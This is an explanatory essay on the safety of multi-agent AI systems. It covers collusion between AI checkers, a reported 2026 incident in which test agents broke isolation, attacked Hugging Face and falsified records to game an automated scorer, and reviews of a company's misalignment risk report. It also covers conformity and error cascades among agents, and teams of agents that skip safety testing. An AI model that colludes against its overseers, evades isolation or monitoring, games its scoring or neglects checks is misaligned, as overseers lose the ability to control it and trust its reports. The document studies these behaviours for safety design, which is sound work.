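#### The collusion objection and Drexler's reply

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Developers might think they were pitting AIs against each other while the whole group behaved like a single agent. Copies of one model might not need to communicate, because each could expect the others to make the same decision.

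Collusion would be harder to detect than shared blind spots. A team can estimate how often two checkers miss the same planted bug, but colluding systems could report ordinary bugs and stay silent only about the plans that matter to them. A low joint miss rate on planted bugs would then be weak evidence of a low rate on those plans.

Drexler agrees that AIs could collude but denies that they inevitably would, because collusion depends on many conditions. It is easier when the systems are alike, share an aim, know a lot about each other, and interact repeatedly. Developers can make it harder by using varied systems, restricting what each one knows and remembers, giving it a single task at a time, and rewarding it for exposing faults in the others. Adding participants also makes collusion harder to sustain, because any one of them could reveal it.

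This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but companies may not create the conditions that discourage collusion, because those conditions also make agents less useful. A company that wants agents to finish a long project together has good reasons to give them a shared memory, free communication and a common goal, and to run copies of its best model in every role. Karnofsky is more cautious than Drexler. He lists checks and balances as one approach that might work, along with better ways to read a model's internal activity and AIs with deliberately limited abilities.

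### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI gives some evidence of how agents behave when they can cooperate against the rules. On 8 July 2026, the company began a cybersecurity test that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be fully isolated from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

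About 1,200 agents found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in getting a passing score some other way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

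Of the 533 agents that were active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined, so most of the roughly 500 board users who never took part had not refused to. The agents that joined recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because they thought the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent decided not to take part at all after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious.

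A refusal rate of a few per cent could be enough for Drexler's purposes if the refusals were independent and led to effective warnings. If 5% of agents would refuse and raise the alarm, independently of one another, a group of 100 would contain at least one of them 99% of the time. But an agent that declines to join may not warn anyone, and a warning helps only if it reaches a person who can act on it. The refusals may not be independent either, because an agent that has read hundreds of messages from willing participants may be more likely to go along.

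The incident was not a fair test of what Drexler proposed. OpenAI had not assigned these agents to watch each other, and nearly all the conditions that favour collusion were present. The agents had similar tasks and a lasting way to communicate, and most were copies of one model. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased internal model and only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. No one can tell from this incident how a varied group of agents with limited memories and rewards for exposing misconduct would have behaved.

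It is much stronger evidence about isolation. Drexler's reply relies on developers controlling what agents know and whom they can contact. OpenAI intended to have that control but lost it, and apparently did not notice at first how far the contact had spread.

The agents' willingness to make sacrifices is also a problem for plans that rely on rewards. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, and one coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers. If agents will give up their own scores to help the others, a reward for reporting them may not be enough to make them do so. However, the recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so the sacrifice may often have been small.

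None of this required a plan against humanity. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and the attempts to falsify records that the investigators saw were aimed at the automated scorer. The agents also coordinated imperfectly, sometimes duplicating work or coming into conflict. Collusion can therefore start from a shared goal as ordinary as passing a test, and it can do serious damage even when the agents are fairly bad at it.

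The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. So the report's figures for how many agents joined are more informative than anything it implies about why nobody stopped them sooner.

### Does low risk at Anthropic rest on safeguards?

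A company may be safe for now because its protections work, or because its models aren't yet capable of getting past them. METR had to separate these explanations when it reviewed the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The report combines both kinds of argument. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without being caught) and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims that monitoring, restricted working environments and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers.

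In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

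Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment is a kind of defence in depth, with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic concludes from each that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and rates it "very unlikely" overall. Combining them justifies the stronger rating only if they are unlikely to be misleading for the same reason. If models can recognise when someone is testing them, both the current tests and the good record of earlier models become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a model's opinion of the case for its own safety adds little independent support.

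Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had reached a similar conclusion in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreeing that the risk was low partly because of what Claude Opus 4 could not do.

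Limited capability is an unusual layer of protection because developers are working to remove it. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic had already built two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model by August and was using the stronger one heavily for its own work. It had also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. As models improve, the other layers will have to replace the protection that limited capability provides now, and more capable models may be better at getting past those layers too. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, the company could lose this protection before it has tested whether the other layers are enough.

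## What happens to errors when agents read each other's work?

Errors often spread when agents read each other's work. A model that answers correctly alone fairly often switches to a wrong answer after seeing one from another agent, and agents that keep reading each other can all come to rely on the same false claim. But cutting off communication would also stop agents from picking up correct answers they would otherwise miss. Teams benefit most when each agent has its own way of checking what it reads.

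Different models make many of the same mistakes even without contact, and communication is another cause of shared errors. Researchers call it conformity when an agent changes its answer because other agents gave a different one. In an error cascade, agents copy a mistake from one agent's output into their own.

### A unanimous wrong group

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 models that anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after receiving a prompt containing the answers other models had supposedly given. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice on general knowledge), GPQA (multiple choice on difficult science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without options). The table shows how often models changed a correct answer to the wrong one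 attributed to the other models.

| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave the same wrong answer, but one gave the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All gave it and claimed to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All gave it with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

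Some correct answers to multiple-choice questions were lucky guesses, and a model loses no knowledge by dropping a guess. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single wrong peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still changed 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, so guessing explains only part of the effect.

Models varied from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. Resistance to errors did not improve with model size, but it did improve with accuracy, at least on multiple-choice questions. On SimpleQA, accuracy made little difference, perhaps because knowing many facts does not help a model check any particular one.

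Conformity can make two checks less independent. Suppose that two reviewing models in the online shop each miss 10% of faulty changes, independently, so that both miss 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, a wrong approval may make it drop a correct objection. Suppose this happens 11.2% of the time, the rate for one wrong peer on MMLU. The second reviewer then misses 20.1% of the faults that the first approved (10%, plus 11.2% of the other 90%), and the share missed by both doubles to 2.0%. At the SimpleQA rate of 42.5%, both miss 4.8%. These rates may not apply to code review, but a team can easily avoid the problem by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer.

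### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

An instruction to stand firm is meant to stop a model from adopting its peers' errors, but it also makes the model ignore their correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers are right.

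The researchers tested five prompts meant to reduce conformity. Every prompt that clearly raised resistance also clearly lowered receptivity. The strongest, Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. A prompt the researchers wrote themselves to make models decide purely on the merits raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7.

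Whether reflection is worthwhile depends on how good the peers are. It saves 7.9 answers per 100 cases in which a right model meets wrong peers, but loses 15.3 per 100 cases in which a wrong model meets right peers. It therefore produces a net gain only if the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. Reflection would harm an agent whose peers are usually right when they disagree with it.

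Asking models to reason step by step before answering sometimes improved both measures. On MMLU subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed clearly on subjects that depend on memory. Reasoning did no better than the other prompts on GPQA, where the models got only 37% of answers right on their own, so their reasoning was often wrong too.

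This makes sense, because a correct calculation gives the model evidence that did not come from its peers. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects only after they noticed the pattern, which weakens the result, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. For the online shop, an agent could calculate whether a 10% discount on €40 is €4, but it would have to look up how the shop rounds half a cent.

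### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared how often peers' answers misled and corrected four small models. Each model answered 2,500 questions, then answered them again after seeing answers from six invented peers. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

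The difference is less clear than the title suggests. The right answer already had the most votes in the comparison condition, so a unanimous wrong group was a much bigger change than a unanimous right one. Without that baseline, the two figures are fairly close, at 62.9% and 51.5%. The peers also gave no reasons, and Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder for it.

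Hussain and Nielbo's larger models were instead easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, they corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when their peers agreed on the right one, but gave up only 22.8% of their right answers when their peers agreed on a wrong one. The difference had the same direction on GPQA (70.0% and 54.8%) and SimpleQA (94.3% and 71.0%). Whether models are easier to mislead or to correct therefore depends on the model, the questions and the baseline.

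### Who the peers are

Models also respond to who their peers supposedly are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, assigned 12 models and their invented peers to groups. Some groups were meaningful, such as AI systems and humans, and others were arbitrary colours, "blue" and "green". Without any groups, the models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. It fell furthest, to 4.2%, when the groups were colours.

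The drop occurred because the models gave less weight to outsiders, who happened to be wrong in this test, not because they became better at finding errors. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, adding a peer from the other group who gave the right answer raised conformity to 21.4%. When the models reasoned before answering, conformity in the condition without groups fell to 6.7%, and most of the group effects disappeared.

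More capable models can also be misled by their peers. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told three models that other AI systems had agreed on an answer that was in fact wrong. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on general assistant tasks and from 100% to 23% on software tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not swayed at all. Peers from the model's own family reduced accuracy more than a mixed group did, and swapping the order of two peers could change accuracy by 24 points.

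A team that uses a reviewer from another developer should consider whether the coding agent needs to know who made the reviewer. Removing the names takes almost no effort, and if they make the agent dismiss the reviewer's objections, the team loses some of the benefit of using a different model.

### What a model still represents after it yields

A model that adopts the group's answer may still carry information that supports its own answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain and then its capital, Madrid. Three scripted peers all gave a wrong capital, such as Rome, and nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain.

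The researchers then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words it is close to producing. They checked whether the missing middle step (here, Spain) ranked among the top 100 candidates more often than an unrelated alternative. In models that had given in, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 and 24 points for two others, and only 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models, so the models were not just reading the middle step back from their earlier answers.

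Calling this a secret belief would go too far, because the question itself leads to Spain and the models that gave in also represented the middle step behind the peers' answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original middle step, only the two Qwen models returned to their first answer. Still, if five agents in a debate agree, some may have gone along with the answer even though nothing inside the model supported it over the alternative.

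In the same experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, but on 89% when the researchers hid that answer.

### Real messages and running totals

The experiments so far used scripted peers, except for an exploratory live debate in Ni and Zou's study. Researchers wrote the peers' answers into a prompt, which let them control exactly what each model read. Real agents explain their answers and make more natural mistakes, so they could influence a model more or less than scripted peers do.

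*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a single hand-off between two agents, using real messages. The first agent drafted an answer, and the second received the draft and the evidence it needed to solve the task itself. The researchers compared the second agent's answers with and without the draft, testing five different models as the second agent on five sets of tasks.

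The receivers abandoned 11.1% of the answers they would have got right without the draft, and 32% in the worst combination. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined closely, the receiver copied the sender's specific wrong answer. The receiver often cited the right evidence in its written reasoning and then gave the wrong answer.

Drafts also corrected some mistakes. For receivers that already had the evidence, these corrections almost offset the copied errors, and the draft changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (95% interval −4.1 to +3.3). A better sender made fewer errors, but receivers still copied the ones that remained. Relabelling the draft as unverified tool output made no clear difference, which suggests that Soffer and colleagues' group effects may not apply to ordinary hand-offs.

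Agents can influence each other even without exchanging messages. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended songs after reading their titles and lyrics. In some groups, each of 720 agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each of the 48 songs. The researchers ran eight such groups for every model and level of influence, all starting with no recommendations.

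Groups of agents running the same model ended up with quite different favourite songs. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose alone did. When the list was also sorted by popularity, this held for all 13. More capable models herded less. The agents generally drifted further from their independent choices than people had in a similar experiment with music downloads, and were less likely to drift back, though the comparison is loose because only the people could listen to the songs.

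### How an error grows in a group

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe cascades with equations like those for an infectious disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a certain false claim in round t. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent takes up the claim after reading another agent that relies on it. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent stops relying on it in any one round. Then:

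sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and don't recover. The second covers agents that take it up now. The product runs over every agent j that agent i reads and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on, assuming their influences are independent.

While the claim is still rare, the expression in square brackets is roughly β times the sum of the sⱼ. Each round then multiplies the spread by about 1 − δ + βρ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ is simply that number. The claim grows at first if the multiplier is above 1, which means:

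βρ > δ

Suppose that five agents all read each other, so that ρ is 4. For groups with this kind of open communication, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. βρ is then 1.48, about 59 times δ. If one agent starts with the false claim, each of the others has a 37% chance of taking it up in the first round. The full equation gives these expected shares:

| Round | Agents relying on the false claim |
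|---|---|
| Start | 20% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 96% |

Faster recovery alone would not prevent the early growth, because δ can't be more than 1. In this group, any β above 0.25 therefore satisfies the condition for growth, even if every agent drops the claim after each round. The designer has to make agents less likely to accept unsupported claims, or let each agent read fewer others. If four workers communicate only with a coordinator, for instance, ρ falls from 4 to 2.

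However, the condition is of limited use. In a one-way chain, no agent's output returns to it, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth, but a false claim can still travel down the chain. Xie and colleagues estimated a β of 0.92 for layered workflows. At that rate, a false claim that starts with the first of five agents would reach the last 72% of the time (0.92⁴), if each agent reads the previous agent's output once and none recovers. Their estimates of δ were also close to zero for every layout, so almost any group with two-way communication would meet the condition. They call their risk score a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

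### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error would spread in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams with agents assigned to review or test the work. A reviewer with no separate information about the data source has little reason to question such a notice.

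Ordinary mistakes probably spread less, because models treat their instructions as more authoritative than a message from another agent. When the researchers inserted a plainly worded false claim in a message rather than in the instructions, it rarely reached the final result, although in one setting it did so in 47% of runs.

How far a false claim spread also depended on which agent it started with. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other.

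Xie and colleagues then tried to contain false claims by tracing where they came from. Their software sits between the agents and splits every message into claims. It compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones, passes on claims that the record supports, and returns any message that contradicts the record to its sender. It labels the remaining claims as unverified or checks them against a knowledge base, depending on how strict the team wants it to be.

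In tests with planted false claims, some persuasively worded, the software kept the final result clean in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review, and the fastest used about 1.7 times as many.

When the researchers removed only the software's ability to block messages, the result stayed clean in just 3% of runs, about the same as with no protection. The software also had a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose, so a team without a reliable reference for its claims would probably get less protection.

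### Predicting which agent passes errors on

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to use the behaviour of individual agents to predict where errors were likely to spread. They ran each workflow with and without a deliberate error and measured how much the error changed every agent's input and output. As a simplified example, if one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on 50%, about 40% should reach the end. The actual method tracks several types of error at once and combines all the paths through the workflow.

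The predictions ranked workflows and conditions well. Their average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that left out the individual agents. However, they estimate how much the content of the final output will change, not how often the answer will be wrong. Yu and colleagues also released ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions in ten areas for studying how errors spread.

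The method can also identify an agent that needs help. Giving that agent documents relevant to the question raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens. The baseline system had no such documents, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

### Do teams really multiply errors by 17?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on equal computing budgets, in 260 configurations covering nine models and six sets of tasks. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, a much-quoted figure, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times.

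The researchers estimated the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 from execution traces, the records of what agents wrote while they worked. These figures measure trace-level amplification, which the researchers define as the extra work that arises from coordination failures. By their estimate, the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, a ratio they call task-level amplification.

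| System | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The values in the last column come from applying the task-level formula to the overall completion rates, and they are slightly lower than the researchers' own range. By this measure, only the independent agents did clearly worse than a single agent.

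The 17.2 figure is also poor evidence that agents mislead each other, because the independent agents never read each other's work. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them. And once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems, trace-level amplification did not significantly predict performance by itself.

The type of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. Teams with a coordinator completed 63% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent, because several agents could research different parts of a question at once. The same kind of team completed 28% of tasks in a planning game where each step depends on the last, compared with 57% for a single agent. The study's most robust finding was that extra agents help little or not at all once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of the tasks.

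Checking each other's work seemed to reduce some errors. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in teams where a coordinator or other agents checked the work, and rose by 4.6% among independent agents. But the teams used part of their fixed budget on communication, which may be why fewer factual errors did not lead to many more completed tasks.

### Designing the hand-offs

Agents should record an answer before they see anyone else's, mainly so that the system can compare the answers. Answering first doesn't reliably protect an agent from other agents' mistakes. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, receivers that had already answered still adopted the sender's mistakes once the message arrived. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents work out an answer before seeing their peers' answers, but the models in their reasoning test could see those answers from the start. Keeping an agent's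 first answer in view might help, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B.

It is safer to have an ordinary program compare sub-agents' answers, such as their prices for the same order, than to have the sub-agents do it. If they read each other's work first, one may adopt the other's price, removing the disagreement that would have revealed a mistake. For the same reason, agents reviewing a change should not see how many others have already approved it.

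Agents should also pass on evidence that the next agent can check, such as a file, a test result or a dated web page. A short explanation is not enough, because wrong peers in Hussain and Nielbo's study were slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason. If the shop's search tool finds an old page about rounding, the agent should pass on the page and its date along with the conclusion that prices round down, so that the next agent has a chance to notice that the page is out of date.

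A sender's evidence can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. In Gong and colleagues' study, one sender's wrong drafts raised accuracy by 19.1 points on questions the receiver could not solve alone. When such a draft helped, the right answer usually appeared somewhere in the sender's reasoning. The same sender's wrong drafts lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone, although there were only 18 of these. A sensible compromise may be to pass on the evidence but withhold the conclusion until the receiver has recorded its own.

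Teams should check work when one agent passes it to another, especially early on and when many agents will read the same output. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, there had been one round of contaminated work before an intervention at the second step, compared with almost four before one at the sixth. The shop's coding agent could test a sub-agent's price calculation on past orders before any other agent uses it.

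Deleting messages that look doubtful requires an accurate check. On the database tasks in Gong and colleagues' study, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but removing a right one lowered it by 20.7, so deleting drafts helps only if at least 66% of the deleted ones are wrong (20.7 / (10.9 + 20.7)). On a set of questions where the sender made fewer mistakes, the threshold was 94%. Receivers did better when told exactly where the error was than when given a general warning, so a check that rejects a price calculation should also report which past order came out wrong.

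## How far should an agent rely on others to do their part?

An agent should do its own part as carefully as if nobody would check it, and rely on others mainly for results that somebody can verify. If every agent leaves the checking to the next one, nobody checks the work. But an agent that trusts no one repeats work that others have done and refuses tasks that other safeguards would have made safe.

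Work grows quickly when agents don't rely on each other. If five agents work in a row and each repeats all the earlier work before adding its own, together they do 15 units of work instead of five. Checking earlier work usually takes less work than repeating it, but it can still add a lot. In tests reported in *Sherlock* (2025), adding a single verifier to one output multiplied the cost by up to 53.2 and the delay by up to 28.9.

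### The careless author

Suppose a coding agent misses 5% of the errors in its own work, and a reviewer misses 20% of those that remain. Then only 1% of errors get through. If the agent grows careless because it has a reviewer and misses 30%, then 6% get through, which is more than the 5% a careful agent would let through with no reviewer.

| Author misses | Reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
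|---|---|---|
| 5% | no reviewer | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 60% | 18% |

In the last row the reviewer has grown careless too, because it trusts the author.

This reviewer stops four errors in five, so the author's miss rate has to grow fivefold before the reviewer does more harm than good. Relying on a reviewer to catch errors, and so taking less care, is most dangerous when the reviewer is weak. If the reviewer misses 80% of the remaining errors, its benefit disappears once the author's miss rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

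The reviewer catches 4 of every 100 errors while the author is careful and 24 once the author is careless, so a team could easily think the reviewer has become six times as useful when the system has got worse. To notice the change, the team has to count the errors in the author's work before review.

### Do models take less care when someone else will check?

Sagan assumed that guards shirk when they have colleagues, and the example above assumes the same about an author. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly in language models, which would mean giving them the same task with and without notice of a later check and counting their mistakes. A few experiments come close.

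#### Teams that nobody held responsible

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software alone and in teams. In one task, the software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The test set had 28 sepsis patients among 100, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, would have brought the average cost to $1,445.

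In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders that ran on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for programs the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to find out that it missed patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

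Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to test the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and for one coder to be responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file.

This is good evidence that agents in a team can neglect the overall task, but weaker evidence of shirking. Each coder had a narrow assignment, and staying within it is partly following instructions. The behaviours also explained less in a second task, recommending news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

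#### Paying to protect another agent

Cost also affects whether a model checks something for another agent. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, and checking means paying a fee and giving up a reward of its own. As the fee rose from 0.15 to 0.40 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of checking fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 always checked when it was free, but only 13.3% of the time when the fee was 0.40.

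Malenfant then fixed the other agent's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward went to the model under test. GPT-5.6 Sol acted almost exactly in its own interest. It never paid when its share was just too small to make paying worthwhile, and always did when its share was just large enough. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying left it worse off, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%.

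A model that maximises its score in a game with stated rewards is arguably playing it as intended, so these results don't show that models are lazy. But they do suggest that if a company judges its coding agent only on finished features and counts every test against the agent's budget, the agent may skip tests that mainly protect someone else.

#### Being told that someone may check

In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did tell models about a possible check, but they measured honesty rather than care. Seven models filled in records such as tax forms from given facts. A notice that the record might be checked raised false reporting in 5 of 35 combinations of model and task, lowered it in 7, and made no difference in 23. In many of those 23, the notice probably made no difference because the models rarely filed false records anyway. A possible check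 might also deter lies while encouraging carelessness, which this test could not detect.

The "loafing" that Shehata and Li report is conformity to a wrong group answer, not carelessness from expecting a later check. In one condition, 68% of the models' written reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were right, so the models had often reasoned correctly and then discarded the result.

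*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models checking work became more lenient after the conversation had included an audit and repair of a different item, although the wording of the new task was identical. Making mistakes easy to undo might also reduce care, but *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes this as a largely unexamined question.

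A team could run the missing experiment on its own agent by giving it similar tasks, mentioning the reviewer in half of them, and counting errors before any review. The team would need about 435 tasks in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of tasks with an error. Until someone has done this, a team loses nothing by leaving the reviewer out of the coding agent's instructions.

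### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers can also make reliance safer by writing down exactly what each part relies on. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which Jayadev Misra, Mani Chandy, Cliff Jones and other computer scientists developed in the early 1980s, each part must produce its specified result only if the parts around it meet stated conditions.

In the online shop, the agent that calculates prices might guarantee correct totals if it receives the current rounding rule. The search tool might unconditionally guarantee that it returns the current rule. Together, these guarantees ensure correct totals, and the team can check each part separately. If a total is wrong, the team can identify which guarantee failed.

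The argument can fail when the promises are circular. Suppose the coding agent promises correct code if the reviewer points out its mistakes, while the reviewer promises to point out mistakes if the agent has tested the code. The agent skips the tests, the reviewer misses the bug, and the shop charges the wrong price. Neither has broken its promise, because neither met the other's condition. "A if B" and "B if A" are both true when A and B are both false.

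Circular promises can still work if each agent's next step depends only on what the other has done so far. For example, two agents that share a budget might each promise not to overspend at the next step as long as the other has not yet overspent. If neither has overspent at the start, neither will at the first step, so neither will at the second, and so on. This reasoning works for promises that something bad will never happen, but not in general for promises that something good will eventually happen. If two agents each promise to send a draft after receiving the other's, they will both wait forever without breaking their promises.

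To fix the shop's circle of conditional promises, the team needs at least one unconditional promise. For example, the gate could promise to run tests with known answers on every change, whatever the coding agent and the reviewer have done.

A written condition is also useful only if someone can enforce it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, distinguish three settings. An organisation may govern every agent in a system, share agreed rules with other organisations, or meet agents on the open internet with no common authority. It has less direct control in each successive setting. The shop can require its own sub-agents to run tests, and could put a similar requirement in its contract with the payment company. It can only guess what a customer's shopping agent will do, so it should assume very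 little about that agent.

### How hard will the car in front brake?

Self-driving cars provide one of the clearest worked examples of assume-guarantee reasoning. A car can't drive at all if it assumes that every other driver might do anything. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for what a car must do and what it may assume about others.

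One rule gives the safe distance behind another car:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a until then. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b. The formula assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than B. The first two terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the car in front could stop. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

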